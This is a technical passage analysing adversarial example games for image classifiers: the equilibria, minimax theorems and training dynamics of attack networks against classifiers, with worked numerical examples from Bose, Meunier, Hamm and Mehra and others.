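For linear classifiers, Bose and colleagues solve the game by hand. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let the classifier compute the score w·x and choose the label with the same sign. Its cross-entropy is ln(1 + exp(−y·(w·x))). An attacker who can move each pixel by ε can lower y·(w·x) by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The best classifier against such an attacker therefore has the weights w* that minimise

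E[ln(1 + exp(−y·(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁))].

If none of these weights is zero, the optimal attack is

g*(x, y) = x − y·ε·sign(w*).

This is the step that the fast gradient sign method would take against w*. It moves all images with the same label by the same amount and involves no randomness. The game adds a guarantee against every linear classifier, because no other weights have a lower loss against this shift than w* does.

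With a single pixel, all the numbers are easy to compute. Let x be +1 or −1, and suppose it agrees with the label 80% of the time, so that yx is 1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. The budget is 0.5, and the classifier has one weight and no constant term. The attack lowers yx from 1 to 0.5 and from −1 to −1.5, which gives a loss of

L(w) = 0.8·ln(1 + e^(−0.5w)) + 0.2·ln(1 + e^(1.5w)).

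Setting the derivative to zero gives

0.4/(1 + e^(0.5w)) = 0.3/(1 + e^(−1.5w)),

which holds at w ≈ 0.31. The loss there is about 0.685, so this is the guaranteed loss v. On clean data, the best weight is ln 4 ≈ 1.39, with a loss of 0.500. The attack has raised the lowest achievable loss most of the way to the ceiling of 0.693.

| Weight | Clean loss | Loss under attack | Clean errors | Errors under attack |
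|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.612 | 0.685 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.39 | 0.500 | 0.764 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 1.007 | 1.563 | 20% | 20% |

The attack causes no extra errors. Moving x by 0.5 never changes its sign, so a classifier with a positive weight still gets 80% right, though its confidence is less justified. With a budget of 0.6, the average of yx under attack is zero, so the best weight is zero and the guaranteed loss is ln 2, the highest possible. Yet every classifier with a positive weight still has an error rate of 20%. Guaranteeing a loss therefore doesn't guarantee errors, even when the attacker has solved the game perfectly.

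The example also shows why the classifier needs to be able to respond. Suppose the budget is 1.5 and the attacker uses all of it, lowering yx to −0.5 or −2.5. Every classifier with a positive weight is then always wrong, but one with a negative weight is always right, because the direction of the shift reveals the label. The attacker does better by shifting only 0.6, which guarantees a loss of ln 2. In this case w* is zero, which is why the formula for g* requires nonzero weights. More generally, an attack network that receives the correct label can leave traces of it in the image, which a classifier can learn to exploit.

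A uniform shift can be the optimal attack even when F is not restricted to linear classifiers. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) studies two classes of data that form bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds of the same shape, centred on opposite sides of the origin. The defender may use any classifier, but the optimal attack still shifts each cloud as a whole, and the best classifier is linear.

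### How large the guarantee can be

If F contains every function and images with different labels are always more than 2ε apart, then v is zero. Each attacked image x′ lies within ε of an original with some label y. Any original with a different label is more than 2ε from that original, so it is more than ε from x′. All originals within ε of x′ therefore have the label y, and a function that gives this label probability 1 for each x′ has zero loss against every attack.

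*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets by searching for the closest pair of images with different labels. The distance between two images was the largest difference at any pixel. The datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet categories.

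| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The classes are more than 2ε apart in all four datasets, though for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet Yang and colleagues first had to remove a few duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. The budgets in *Adversarial Example Games* also meet the condition, although its MNIST budget of 0.3 is fairly close to the limit, since 2ε is 0.6 and the smallest distance between classes is 0.737. The measurements don't include pairs of test images, but there is little reason to expect those to be much closer together.

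So for the class of all functions, the guaranteed loss on these datasets is probably zero. This is hard to reconcile with Bose and colleagues' view that the optimal attack depends primarily on the statistics of the dataset rather than the specifics of a target. When v is zero, every attack is optimal, including one that changes nothing. A positive guarantee on separated data has to come from a limit on what the classifiers in F can do.

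No real architecture can represent every function, and the measurements cover finite datasets, so rare images from different classes may lie closer together than those measured. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also built networks that were accurate and robust on some of these datasets, which suggests that the guarantee could be very small for large networks too. The attacker would then have to rely on the actual target being much worse than the best member of its class.

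If the classes overlapped, the attacker could guarantee some loss against every possible classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the minimum loss for two-class data by drawing a graph with a line between two images with different labels whenever an attacker could turn both into the same image. If there are no lines, the minimum is zero. Suppose there are ten equally common images and one line. The attacker can make the two joined images identical, and the best any classifier can then do is give each label a probability of one half. The other eight images add no loss, so the minimum average loss is 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.14.

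A different argument limits the error rate an attack can guarantee. Let R(f) be the share of images on which some change within the budget makes f wrong. An attack network produces one change within the budget for each image, so the error rate it causes in f cannot exceed R(f). This holds for every f in F, including the most robust one, so no attack can guarantee an error rate above the smallest R(f) in the class.

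RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers that resist attacks, gives an estimate for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, almost exactly what Bose and colleagues used. Its highest confirmed robust accuracy in 2026 is 73.71%, which leaves a worst-case error rate of 26.29%. The table gives this figure and those for the best listed networks of two smaller architectures.

| Class includes | Errors on clean images | Limit on guaranteed errors |
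|---|---|---|
| Best WideResNet-94-16 | 6.32% | 26.29% |
| Best WideResNet-28-10 | 7.84% | 32.27% |
| Best ResNet-18 | 15.41% | 44.46% |

Each limit includes errors that the classifier makes without any attack. Against a class that includes the first network, an attack can guarantee at most about 20 points of extra errors.

These limits could be somewhat too low, since the leaderboard figures come from running attacks, and a better attack might find more errors. A better attack lowered the figure for one entry, a modified version of the leading network, from 75.28% to 73.10%. The limits could also be too high, because F contains every setting of the weights, including robust ones that nobody has found. Better training methods can therefore lower the limits without any change to the class.

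The leading network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, in which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained on 300 million synthetic images. They extrapolate that robust accuracy will level off near 90% with more computation, which would lower the limit on guaranteed errors to about 10%. In a small study, they estimated that people also get only about 90% of the attacked images right, because some no longer look like their original label. This seems compatible with the proof that a perfectly robust classifier exists for separated data, because the classifier in that proof compares pixel distances to the original images and can recover a label that a person would reject. If people and networks do level off at 90%, many of the answers still counted as errors are arguably not mistakes.

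An attacker who knows more about the target can exceed the limit. The ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 0.0%, so if F contained only networks like it, the guaranteed success rate could be as high as 100%. But the representative classifier in the game trains on attacked images, which makes it unlike an ordinarily trained network. The game's objective still covers the wider class, and success rates above the limit depend on the target being less robust than the most robust member of that class.

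The clean-data term helps here only if robust classifiers do noticeably worse on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust classifiers were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images, but the smallest gap was only 0.1 points. No robust classifier on the leaderboard exceeds 95.23% accuracy on clean images, so an attacker who knew that the target exceeds 96% could rule them all out. The λ term only penalizes a robust classifier in proportion to its clean loss, so one that is nearly as good as an ordinary network on clean data remains a strong opponent at any moderate λ.

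## Whether the game has an equilibrium

The attacker's guarantee, L(f, g*) ≥ v, holds whether or not the game has an equilibrium. But Bose and colleagues state that it has one and use this result to justify training the two networks against each other.

### What an equilibrium adds

In symbols, an equilibrium of this game is a pair (f*, g*) for which

L(f*, g) ≤ L(f*, g*) ≤ L(f, g*)

for every classifier f in F and every attack g within the budget. The right-hand inequality is the attacker's guarantee. The left-hand one concerns the classifier: no attack within the budget can raise the average loss of f* above v. So f* is as robust as any classifier in F can be.

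An equilibrium also gives training a fixed goal, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. If the game has no equilibrium, at least one player can always improve by changing its strategy, whatever pair training has reached. Gradient steps may still fail to find an equilibrium that exists.

An equilibrium also helps in measuring progress. For any pair (f, g), the guarantee of g is at most the maximin, and the worst-case loss of f is at least the minimax. If the guarantee is 1.4 and the worst-case loss is 1.5, both strategies are within 0.1 of optimal. But if the maximin is 1.0 and the minimax is 1.5, the guarantee and the worst-case loss always differ by at least 0.5, so a large difference between them no longer shows that either player can improve.

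### Proposition 1

Proposition 1 in Bose and colleagues is the basis for the claim. It states that

min_f max_g L(f, g) = max_g min_f L(f, g)

under four premises:

- The loss is convex in the classifier's output, so averaging two outputs never produces a higher loss than the average of the two losses. Cross-entropy has this property. If two classifiers give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average loss is 1.20, while the averaged output of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.
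- The distance is convex, so every image on the straight line between two permitted images is also permitted.
- The class F is convex. If it contains two classifiers, it also contains the classifier that outputs their average, in any proportions.
- The attacker can use any measurable function within the budget. Measurability is a technical condition that makes the average loss well defined.

The proof replaces g with p_g, the joint distribution of attacked images and labels that g produces. The loss depends on g only through p_g, so we can treat the attacker as choosing from the set of distributions that permitted attacks produce. The average loss is linear in this distribution, since an even mixture of two distributions has the average of their losses, and it is convex in f by the first premise. Adding the clean-data term λ·C(f) preserves both properties, because the term is convex in f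 and does not depend on the attack.

The set of distributions must also be convex, which is why the attacker needs randomness. To mix the distributions of two attacks g₁ and g₂, the attacker uses part of the random draw z as a coin toss and applies whichever attack comes up. The coin toss must be independent of any part of z that g₁ and g₂ use. Bose and colleagues invoke the convexity of the distance at this step, but they don't need it, because the coin toss selects one of two images already within the budget rather than blending them.

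The last step uses a minimax theorem that Ky Fan published in 1953. One player must have a compact convex set of strategies, and the payoff must be concave and upper semicontinuous in those strategies. The other player must have a convex set of strategies, and the payoff must be convex in them. Compactness means, roughly, that any sequence of strategies has a subsequence that converges to a strategy in the set. Upper semicontinuity means that the payoff cannot jump down when the sequence reaches its limit. Here the attacker's distributions form the compact set.

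Bose and colleagues name two convex classes: all measurable functions, and linear classifiers on fixed features, such as the polynomial features in the two-moons experiment.

### The reviewers' objections

In their published reviews, two of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Bose and colleagues' paper disputed Proposition 1. One pointed out that Fan's theorem needs a payoff that is convex in the classifier, a condition that fails for a deep network. The other wrote that the proposition "seems to be false", because a convex set of classifiers is not enough if the payoff on that set isn't convex.

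After the authors replied, the first of these reviewers accepted that the payoff is convex in f and concave in p_g, but still objected that the proposition is about g and that the mapping from g to p_g is not linear. The other reviewer also saw no reason to identify g with p_g. Neither went on to support the paper, though a third reviewer thought the mathematics looked sound.

The objection that the payoff is not concave in g is correct, but it does not invalidate the exchange of min and max. Suppose one attack moves a point from 0 to −1 and another moves it from 0 to +1. Averaging the two functions leaves the point at 0, which may be no attack at all. But the attacker can toss a coin to choose between the functions instead of averaging them. The exchange only requires the min-max and max-min values to be equal, and neither value changes if the attacker chooses functions rather than the distributions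 they produce.

The objection about deep networks is more serious, though it limits where the proposition applies and does not refute it. Even a network with one hidden unit can have a loss that is not convex in its weights. One such network computes the score a·max(0, bx) and has the loss ln(1 + exp(−y·score)). For the input x = 1 with label y = +1, the loss is 0.313 at a = b = 1 and 0.693 at a = b = −1, which average to 0.503. Averaging the weights gives a = b = 0, where the loss is 0.693, but convexity would require it to be at most 0.503.

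Averaging the outputs gives a score of 0.5 for this input and a loss of 0.474, consistent with the first premise. The averaged classifier computes x/2 for all inputs, but no network in the class can do so, because a·max(0, bx) is zero on at least one side of the origin for any a and b. The class is therefore not convex.

The same problem arises with larger architectures. A single ResNet-18 generally cannot compute the average of two ResNet-18 networks' outputs. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that networks with a fixed architecture do not meet the premises, and they write in their appendix that they "do not prove this result for neural networks". They argue that networks are still good candidates for approximating the equilibrium, because networks can approximate any function and form an "almost convex" set.

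A network with two hidden units can compute x/2, and a sufficiently wide network can run two smaller ones side by side and average them. But the attacker in the no-box setting usually wants to attack a particular architecture, whose width is fixed. A theorem that the game has an approximate equilibrium would have to bound how much is lost by staying within that architecture, and Bose and colleagues provide no such bound. The result they cite on approximate minimax in a related game relies on a detailed analysis of certain architectures. Their abstract's claim that the game has an equilibrium therefore applies to convex classes, and none of the architectures in their image experiments is known to form a convex class.

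### Gaps in the proof

Even for convex classes, the proof leaves a few steps open. Bose and colleagues say that the set of attack distributions is closed "and thus compact", because closed subsets of compact sets are compact. This requires a compact set that contains the attack distributions. Images meet this requirement because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the set of all probability distributions over images and labels is compact. The argument fails for unbounded inputs. For example, the distributions that put all their mass on 1, on 2, on 3 and so on form a closed set, but no subsequence of them converges, so the set is not compact.

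*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that the set of attacked distributions is compact without assuming that the inputs are bounded. For any small δ, some compact region contains at least 1 − δ of the original data. Enlarging that region by ε in every direction keeps it compact if closed balls in the input space are compact, as they are in ordinary finite-dimensional space. An attack moves each input by at most ε, so data that starts in the original region stays in the enlarged one, and every attacked distribution has at least 1 − δ of its mass there. Prokhorov's theorem then implies that every sequence of attacked distributions has a convergent subsequence.

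The proof still has to show that the limit is a permitted attack. Each attack in the sequence gives a joint distribution of original and attacked examples, in which the two examples in each pair have the same label and are within ε of each other. A subsequence of these distributions also converges, and its limit keeps both properties.

Another gap in the proof is that Bose and colleagues don't check upper semicontinuity. This condition holds for networks with continuous outputs and a bounded loss, but it can fail for the class of all measurable functions. For example, a classifier could be wrong at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on but right at exactly 0. Attacks that move an image to those points would all fool the classifier, but their limit, which moves the image to 0, would not. So with continuous pixel values, the proof does not cover the class of all measurable functions, which is one of the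 two classes that the paper names.

A recent result fills this gap. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, study all measurable classifiers that output probabilities, with any finite number of labels and a convex loss that may be unbounded. For cross-entropy and a fixed budget, they show that the minimax equals

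1 − inf [m(X) + Σᵢ KL(pᵢ | m)],

where the infimum, or greatest lower bound, is over attacks and over m. Here pᵢ is the distribution of attacked images with label i, scaled by how common the label is, m is any positive measure on the images, and m(X) is its total mass. KL(pᵢ | m) is the integral of ln(dpᵢ/dm) with respect to pᵢ.

This is the attacker's problem from the last section. For a fixed attack, the best m is the sum of the pᵢ, which is the overall distribution of attacked images. Its total mass is 1, and each ratio dpᵢ/dm is the probability of label i given the image. The expression then reduces to the conditional entropy of the label, so the minimax equals the highest conditional entropy that an attack can produce, which is the maximin for the class of all functions.

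Even if the game's minimax and maximin values are equal, it may have no equilibrium. Fan's theorem provides a best attack, but the classifier's side may approach its best value without reaching it. Bose and colleagues write that their minimax result "implies the existence of a Nash equilibrium". *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out that a minimax equality does not imply a Nash equilibrium in general, although the converse is true.

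A one-pixel example shows that the game can lack an equilibrium. Suppose the pixel x is +1 or −1 and always equals the label, the attack budget is 0.5, and the classifier has a single weight w. For positive w, the worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^(−0.5w)), which approaches 0 as w grows but never reaches it. The maximin and minimax values are both 0, but there is no best classifier and therefore no equilibrium.

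*Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) avoids this by allowing infinite scores. It proves that, with two labels and no restriction on the class, the values are equal and both players have optimal strategies for a broad family of losses. García Trillos and García Trillos give an explicit formula for the optimal classifier in their setting, but when the budget is fixed and the dataset is infinite, they have to assume that the formula produces a measurable function. Whether an exact equilibrium exists matters little in practice, because a classifier within 0.001 of the optimum would do just as well and training could find only an approximate equilibrium anyway.

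### Three points on a line

The lack of convexity is harder to get around. Meunier and colleagues illustrate it with three points on a line. Half of the data is at 0 and has the label −1. The other half is split equally between −1 and +1 and has the label +1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1.

The defender has two classifiers. The left classifier outputs +1 for any point left of −0.5, and the right classifier outputs +1 for any point right of 0.5. Each outputs −1 for all other points. Without an attack, each has an error rate of 25% because it misclassifies one of the outer groups.

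Either classifier alone misclassifies every point under attack. Against the left classifier, the attacker moves the points at 0 to −1, where the classifier outputs +1, and the points at −1 to 0, where it outputs −1. The classifier already misclassifies the points at +1 without an attack. The mirror image of this attack defeats the right classifier.

If the defender tosses a coin for each input to choose a classifier, moving the outer points to 0 still always works, because both classifiers output −1 there. But the attacker must move each point at 0 left or right without knowing the result of the toss, and each direction fools only one classifier. Half of these attacks fail, so the average error rate is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%.

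The table gives the error rates for three attacks, all of which move the outer points to 0.

| Points at 0 move to | Left classifier | Right classifier | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 every time | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| +1 every time | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| −1 or +1, by coin toss | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If both sides toss a coin, the game is in equilibrium at a value of 75%. An attacker who always moves the points the same way can guarantee only 50%, because the defender can respond with the classifier that isn't fooled. If the defender commits to a single classifier, the attacker can reach 100%. The gap between 50% and 100% closes only when both sides randomise, as in the texture-and-colour game.

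The first two rows also show that an attack can do as well as possible against the most robust opponent, the even mixture, and still do worse against a single classifier. All three attacks produce a 75% error rate against the mixture, but only the coin toss guarantees at least 75% against each classifier separately.

The defender needs randomness here only because the class is so small. A classifier that always answers +1 would be the better choice if it were available, because it gets only the points at 0 wrong and so has a 50% error rate under any attack. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) shows that when there are two labels and the defender can choose any function, a single deterministic classifier is always enough to make the two values equal for error rates. Randomness matters when the class is restricted, as any class of networks with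 a fixed architecture is.

### Randomising over networks

The main theorem in Meunier and colleagues extends the example to any class of networks by making the classifier's strategy a probability distribution over settings of the weights. Any two such distributions can be mixed, so the set of strategies is convex even when the class of networks isn't. The expected loss is linear in each player's distribution, and Fan's theorem applies without any condition on the architecture.

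The maximin and minimax are equal, even if the loss isn't convex, as long as it is upper semicontinuous in the input and bounded by a single constant across all weights and inputs. The attacker then has an optimal strategy, and the classifier has strategies as close to optimal as desired. An exact equilibrium exists if the class of classifiers is finite, or if the possible weights form a compact set and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the weights.

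A loss that counts errors satisfies these conditions for two labels if the network's output is continuous and a score of exactly zero counts as an error. So v can be an actual error rate in the game that Meunier and colleagues analyse. This is an advantage over Proposition 1, whose convex losses can be high without any extra mistakes.

### An attack on one fixed network

A no-box attack normally targets a single trained network, not a random mixture, but this does not change v. Once the attack is fixed, a mixture's error rate is an average of its members' error rates, which is never below the lowest of them. A defender who responds to a known attack therefore gains nothing by randomising. Meunier and colleagues note that the attacker's problem has the same value for deterministic and random classifiers, so the guarantee still applies to a single fixed network.

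The defender's half of the equilibrium may be missing, because the strategy that holds every attack down to v can be a mixture that no single network reproduces. In the three-point game, a full-access attacker can force 100% errors from either classifier, while the no-box attacker can guarantee only 75%. So the limit from the last section, the smallest worst-case error rate R(f) of any single classifier in F, can be higher than any no-box attack can guarantee. The theorem shows that the exact limit, v, equals the lowest worst-case error rate that mixtures of networks in F can approach. If a mixture had a worst-case error rate of 30%, no attack could guarantee more than 30% against the class, even if each network in the mixture had a higher worst-case error rate on its own.

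It also raises a problem for the training described in *Adversarial Example Games*, where the representative classifier f_c is one network with one setting of its weights. In the three-point game, f_c could be the left or the right classifier, but not the even mixture. In either case, the attacker could do better by moving the points at 0 towards f_c's weak side, and f_c could then do better by switching to the other classifier, so no pair of strategies would be an equilibrium.

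Frank and Niles-Weed conclude from their theorem that an optimal attack in their game is the strongest possible attack against every function that minimises the worst-case loss. They suggest this might explain why attacks transfer between networks. The explanation is plausible for networks that come close to minimising that loss, but ordinarily trained targets are usually far from doing so.

### Why cross-entropy needs a bound

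The theorem of Meunier and colleagues does not cover cross-entropy because cross-entropy has no upper bound. The proof requires the loss to be at most some constant M, so that M minus the loss is never negative.

The theorem also applies to cross-entropy if the networks' scores are limited. If the scores for ten labels always lie between −20 and 20, the loss cannot exceed about 42. With pixel values between 0 and 1, capping the weights is enough to cap the scores. The cap can be as high as one likes, so the theorem covers the networks anyone would use in practice, as long as the classifier may randomise over them.

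Setting a floor on the probabilities has the same effect. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) does this in a similar game, where a generator rewrites texts and a classifier has to label them correctly. It assumes finitely many possible texts and requires every label's probability to be at least a positive number γ. With γ = 0.001, for instance, the loss is at most 6.9. The generator's objective also penalizes departures from a reference model. By von Neumann's theorem, the game then has an equilibrium. But the argument assumes that each player can choose its probabilities freely, so it has the same limitation as Proposition 1 when the players are networks with fixed architectures.

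### Algorithms for finding the mixture

None of these theorems provides a practical way to compute the equilibrium for deep networks. Meunier and colleagues begin with a simpler task, finding the best mixture of L classifiers that have already been trained. At each step, their algorithm attacks the current mixture, measures each classifier's loss on the attacked inputs, and shifts probability towards the classifiers with the lower losses. After T steps, the best mixture found is within

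2δ + 2M·√(L/T)

of the optimum, where δ measures the error in the attack step. With four classifiers and M = 1, it takes 160,000 steps to bring the second term down to 0.01. The first term may be the greater obstacle, since finding the best attack on a mixture is usually NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

For deep networks, Meunier and colleagues use a heuristic version that also trains the classifiers, alternating between training them on attacks against the whole mixture and adjusting the probability of choosing each one. On CIFAR-10, with up to four ResNet-18 networks and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by more than one percentage point in robust accuracy. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. Each result is the better of two runs, and Meunier and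 colleagues say that precise conclusions are difficult to draw. A gain of this size is weak evidence that randomising helps much on real images.

*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes the FRAT algorithm, which updates the networks and their probabilities together. Each network takes a gradient step on the attacked images. The algorithm then multiplies each network's probability by exp(−η·loss), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two networks start at 50% each and have losses of 1 and 2, a step size of 0.5 changes their probabilities to 62% and 38%.

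FRAT's attacker is also random. For each image, it draws a perturbed version at random, with higher-loss versions more likely to be drawn. The procedure is much like PGD with random noise added at each step, so each step takes a similar amount of computation. The attack strategy is an average over all the draws so far, so the latest draw doesn't replace the earlier ones.

Xie and colleagues prove that FRAT's strategies approach a mixed equilibrium at a rate proportional to 1/T, where T is the training time. The proof applies to an idealised version with infinitely small steps and a distribution over all possible weights. It doesn't cover the algorithm they ran on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which takes finite steps and uses a fixed number of networks. That algorithm also has no attack network, since the attacker samples afresh for each image. A no-box attacker could still use the defender's half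 of the method and train an attack network against a weighted mixture of classifiers instead of a single f_c.

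## Training the two networks against each other

Bose and colleagues start with two untrained networks and improve both by gradient steps. In theory, each player finds its best strategy against the other, but neither network ever does so exactly. The result therefore depends on how the updates alternate and how far one network lags behind the other.

### From an image to a perturbation

The attack network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses the image x into a smaller array of numbers, ψ(x). The network uses ψ(x) to compute a probability for each of K categories, where K is the number of labels, and draws one category z at random. The decoder turns ψ(x), z and the correct label y into a perturbation.

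The draw provides the randomness for a mixed strategy, and Bose and colleagues suggest that a category may come to represent a wrong label that the attack targets. With ten labels, the network can produce at most ten versions of any image. The probabilities depend on the image, so the network can randomise its attack on some images and almost always use the same one on others.

A random choice normally blocks backpropagation, because a small change in the probabilities either leaves the chosen category unchanged or switches it abruptly. The Gumbel-softmax trick avoids this by adding random noise to the logarithm of each probability and converting the results into K positive weights that sum to 1. With suitable settings, one weight is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, so the outcome resembles a single draw. But the weights change smoothly with the probabilities, which lets the gradient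 reach the encoder.

The output layer enforces the budget. For each pixel x, it produces a number t between 0 and 1, and the perturbation is ε·(t − x). The altered pixel is (1 − ε)x + εt, which is always a valid brightness and never more than ε from the original. Taken literally, this rule leaves part of the budget unused. A black pixel can brighten by almost ε, but a mid-grey pixel can move by at most ε/2. That hardly matters on MNIST, where nearly all pixels are black or white. On CIFAR-10, a gradient attack with the same budget can move mid-grey pixels twice as far.

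### Up to 20 steps for the attacker

For each batch of images, the attack network updates its weights until it fools the representative classifier f_c or has made 20 updates. The classifier updates its own weights only after the attack network has finished.

The repeated steps keep the attack network close to the best attack on the current f_c. If it lagged far behind, f_c would mostly train on attacks that no longer worked. But this arrangement suits the defender's problem, min_f max_g, better than the attacker's, max_g min_f, because an attack network that takes many steps for each step of f_c is responding to the classifier. The two problems are not guaranteed to have the same value for image networks, so the final attack may be the best one against a single classifier but a poor one against the class, as in the three-point game.

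The training of f_c also departs from the theory. Besides the attacked images and the clean images of the λ term, f_c gets some form of adversarial training, for instance on examples that PGD produced at an earlier step. Bose and colleagues found that this consistently led to the most effective attacks, which they attribute to a robust opponent giving the attack network a richer learning signal. This explanation is plausible because a classifier trained only on the output of g may not resist other attacks, so g can keep succeeding by moving to another weakness peculiar to f_c. PGD training removes many of these weaknesses in advance. It also changes the loss that f_c minimises, so even a perfectly converged run would not produce the theory's optimal attack g_λ.

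### Why the updates can circle

Bose and colleagues partly justify gradient training by pointing out that an equilibrium is a stationary point of the updates, so networks that start at one stay there. This does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium from another starting point.

A toy game shows the difficulty. The attacker controls a number a, the classifier controls a number c, and the loss is a·c. The equilibrium is a = c = 0, since neither player can then change the loss alone. When both players follow the gradient, the attacker changes a in proportion to c, and the classifier changes c in proportion to −a. The table shows what happens when they start from a = 1 and c = 0 with a step size of 0.1.

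| How the players update | Distance from the equilibrium after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Both at once | 1.64 |
| In turn | about 1 (it stays between 0.97 and 1.03) |
| Both at once, looking one step ahead | 0.61 |

While a is positive, the classifier pushes c below zero. A negative c makes the attacker push a below zero, and the classifier then pushes c back above zero. The players spiral away from the equilibrium if they move simultaneously and circle it indefinitely if they take turns.

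Looking ahead fixes this game. Each player computes the gradient at the point where the next step would lead, then applies it from the original position. ExtraAdam, the optimiser that Bose and colleagues chose, combines this look-ahead with Adam, a standard method for adapting step sizes.

The usual proofs that such methods converge require a loss that is convex in the classifier's weights and concave in the attacker's. The toy loss meets both conditions because it is linear in each variable. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, as the example with one hidden unit showed, and it need not be concave in the attack network's weights. Bose and colleagues call convergence for two neural networks an open question and do not address it. Their training could settle at an equilibrium, keep circling, or stop at a point where neither network can improve through small changes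 to its weights but one of them could improve through a large change.

### Eighty rounds of attack and retraining

Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, had already trained an attack network against a classifier. They began with a simpler experiment on MNIST. In each of 80 rounds, they attacked the current classifier with the fast gradient sign method, then retrained it on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 0.2 on their scale is 0.1 on the scale used so far. The table gives error rates at that budget. A fresh attack is one computed against the classifier in that row.

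| Classifier | First attack | Second attack | 80th attack | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.3% | 21.5% | 8.9% | 93.3% |
| Retrained once | 1.1% | 81.6% | 6.7% | 81.6% |
| Retrained twice | 90.4% | 1.0% | 8.2% | 84.0% |
| Retrained 80 times | 8.7% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 13.1% |

Every retrained classifier made very few errors on the attack it had just trained on. But the second retraining raised the error rate on the first attack from 1.1% back to 90.4%. By round 80, the classifier had become moderately robust to the other attacks as well. At a budget of 0.4, however, the final classifier misclassified only 3.1% of freshly attacked images but 68.8% of images from the first attack.

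The attacks had the same weakness. The first attack fooled the original classifier on 93.3% of images, but the 80th fooled it on only 8.9%. This is a problem for a no-box attacker, whose target is an ordinary classifier that was not trained in these rounds. After many rounds, the latest attack can be much less effective against such a classifier than the first.

### Anticipating the attacker's next step

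Adversarial training treats the current attack as fixed while it updates the classifier. Hamm and Mehra argue that the classifier should instead take into account how the attack will respond. Write φ for the classifier's weights, θ for the attack network's weights and L(φ, θ) for the average loss. If the attack responds to φ with θ*(φ), the chain rule gives the slope of the loss that the classifier will really face:

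dL/dφ = ∂L/∂φ + (∂θ*/∂φ)·(∂L/∂θ).

Adversarial training uses only the first term. Finding θ* exactly is too hard, so Hamm and Mehra assume that the attack network takes one gradient step. The second term then has the same effect as a penalty on the classifier, which minimises

L(φ, θ) + (γ/2)·‖∂L/∂θ‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared gradient is large when a small change to the attack network would raise the loss steeply. The penalty therefore steers the classifier away from weights that the attacker could exploit with its next step. In the toy game, ∂L/∂a is c, so the penalty with γ = 1 is c²/2 and pulls c towards zero. After 100 simultaneous steps, the players are then less than 0.01 from the equilibrium.

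If the attack network had already found its best answer, ∂L/∂θ would be zero and the penalty would vanish, so the penalty makes up for an attacker that lags behind. Bose and colleagues address this lag by giving the attacker up to 20 steps, which takes more computation per batch but needs no second derivatives.

A similar penalty works for gradient-sign attacks, with the gradient taken with respect to the attacked images. The penalty lowered the classifier's highest error rate against these attacks at three of the four MNIST budgets, compared with plain alternating updates. At a budget of 0.2, the highest error rate was 8.5% with the penalty and 15.7% without it.

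Then Hamm and Mehra trained an attack network against this hardened classifier. The network was small, with three layers of 300 units, and received the image and its correct label. It produced 95.6% errors on the classifier whose error rate had never exceeded 8.5% at the same budget, and 100% on the classifier from round 80. So the apparent robustness held only against attacks that take a single gradient step. PGD, which takes many, would probably have exposed much of the same weakness, so the result shows how weak the attacks on the first defence were more than it shows any special power of attack networks.

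### Minimax, maximin and plain alternation

Hamm and Mehra next trained classifiers against the attack network from the start, in three ways. The minimax version penalises the classifier as described. The maximin version swaps the roles, so the attacker maximises L − (γ/2)·‖∂L/∂φ‖², which favours attacks whose loss the classifier can reduce only slightly with its next step. The third version alternates plain gradient updates between the two networks, as GAN training does.

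The test error during training settled at a different level in each version, highest for minimax, lowest for maximin, and in between for plain alternation. One would expect this order if the attacker benefits from responding second. If the game had an equilibrium and every version found it, all three levels would be the same. The experiment can't show why they differ. The game between these two architectures may have a gap between its maximin and minimax values, or the training may have stopped at local solutions, which Hamm and Mehra acknowledge are all that anyone can find in practice.

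To compare the finished classifiers, they trained a new attack network against each one:

| Budget (pixels from −1 to 1) | Errors after minimax training | Errors after plain alternation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
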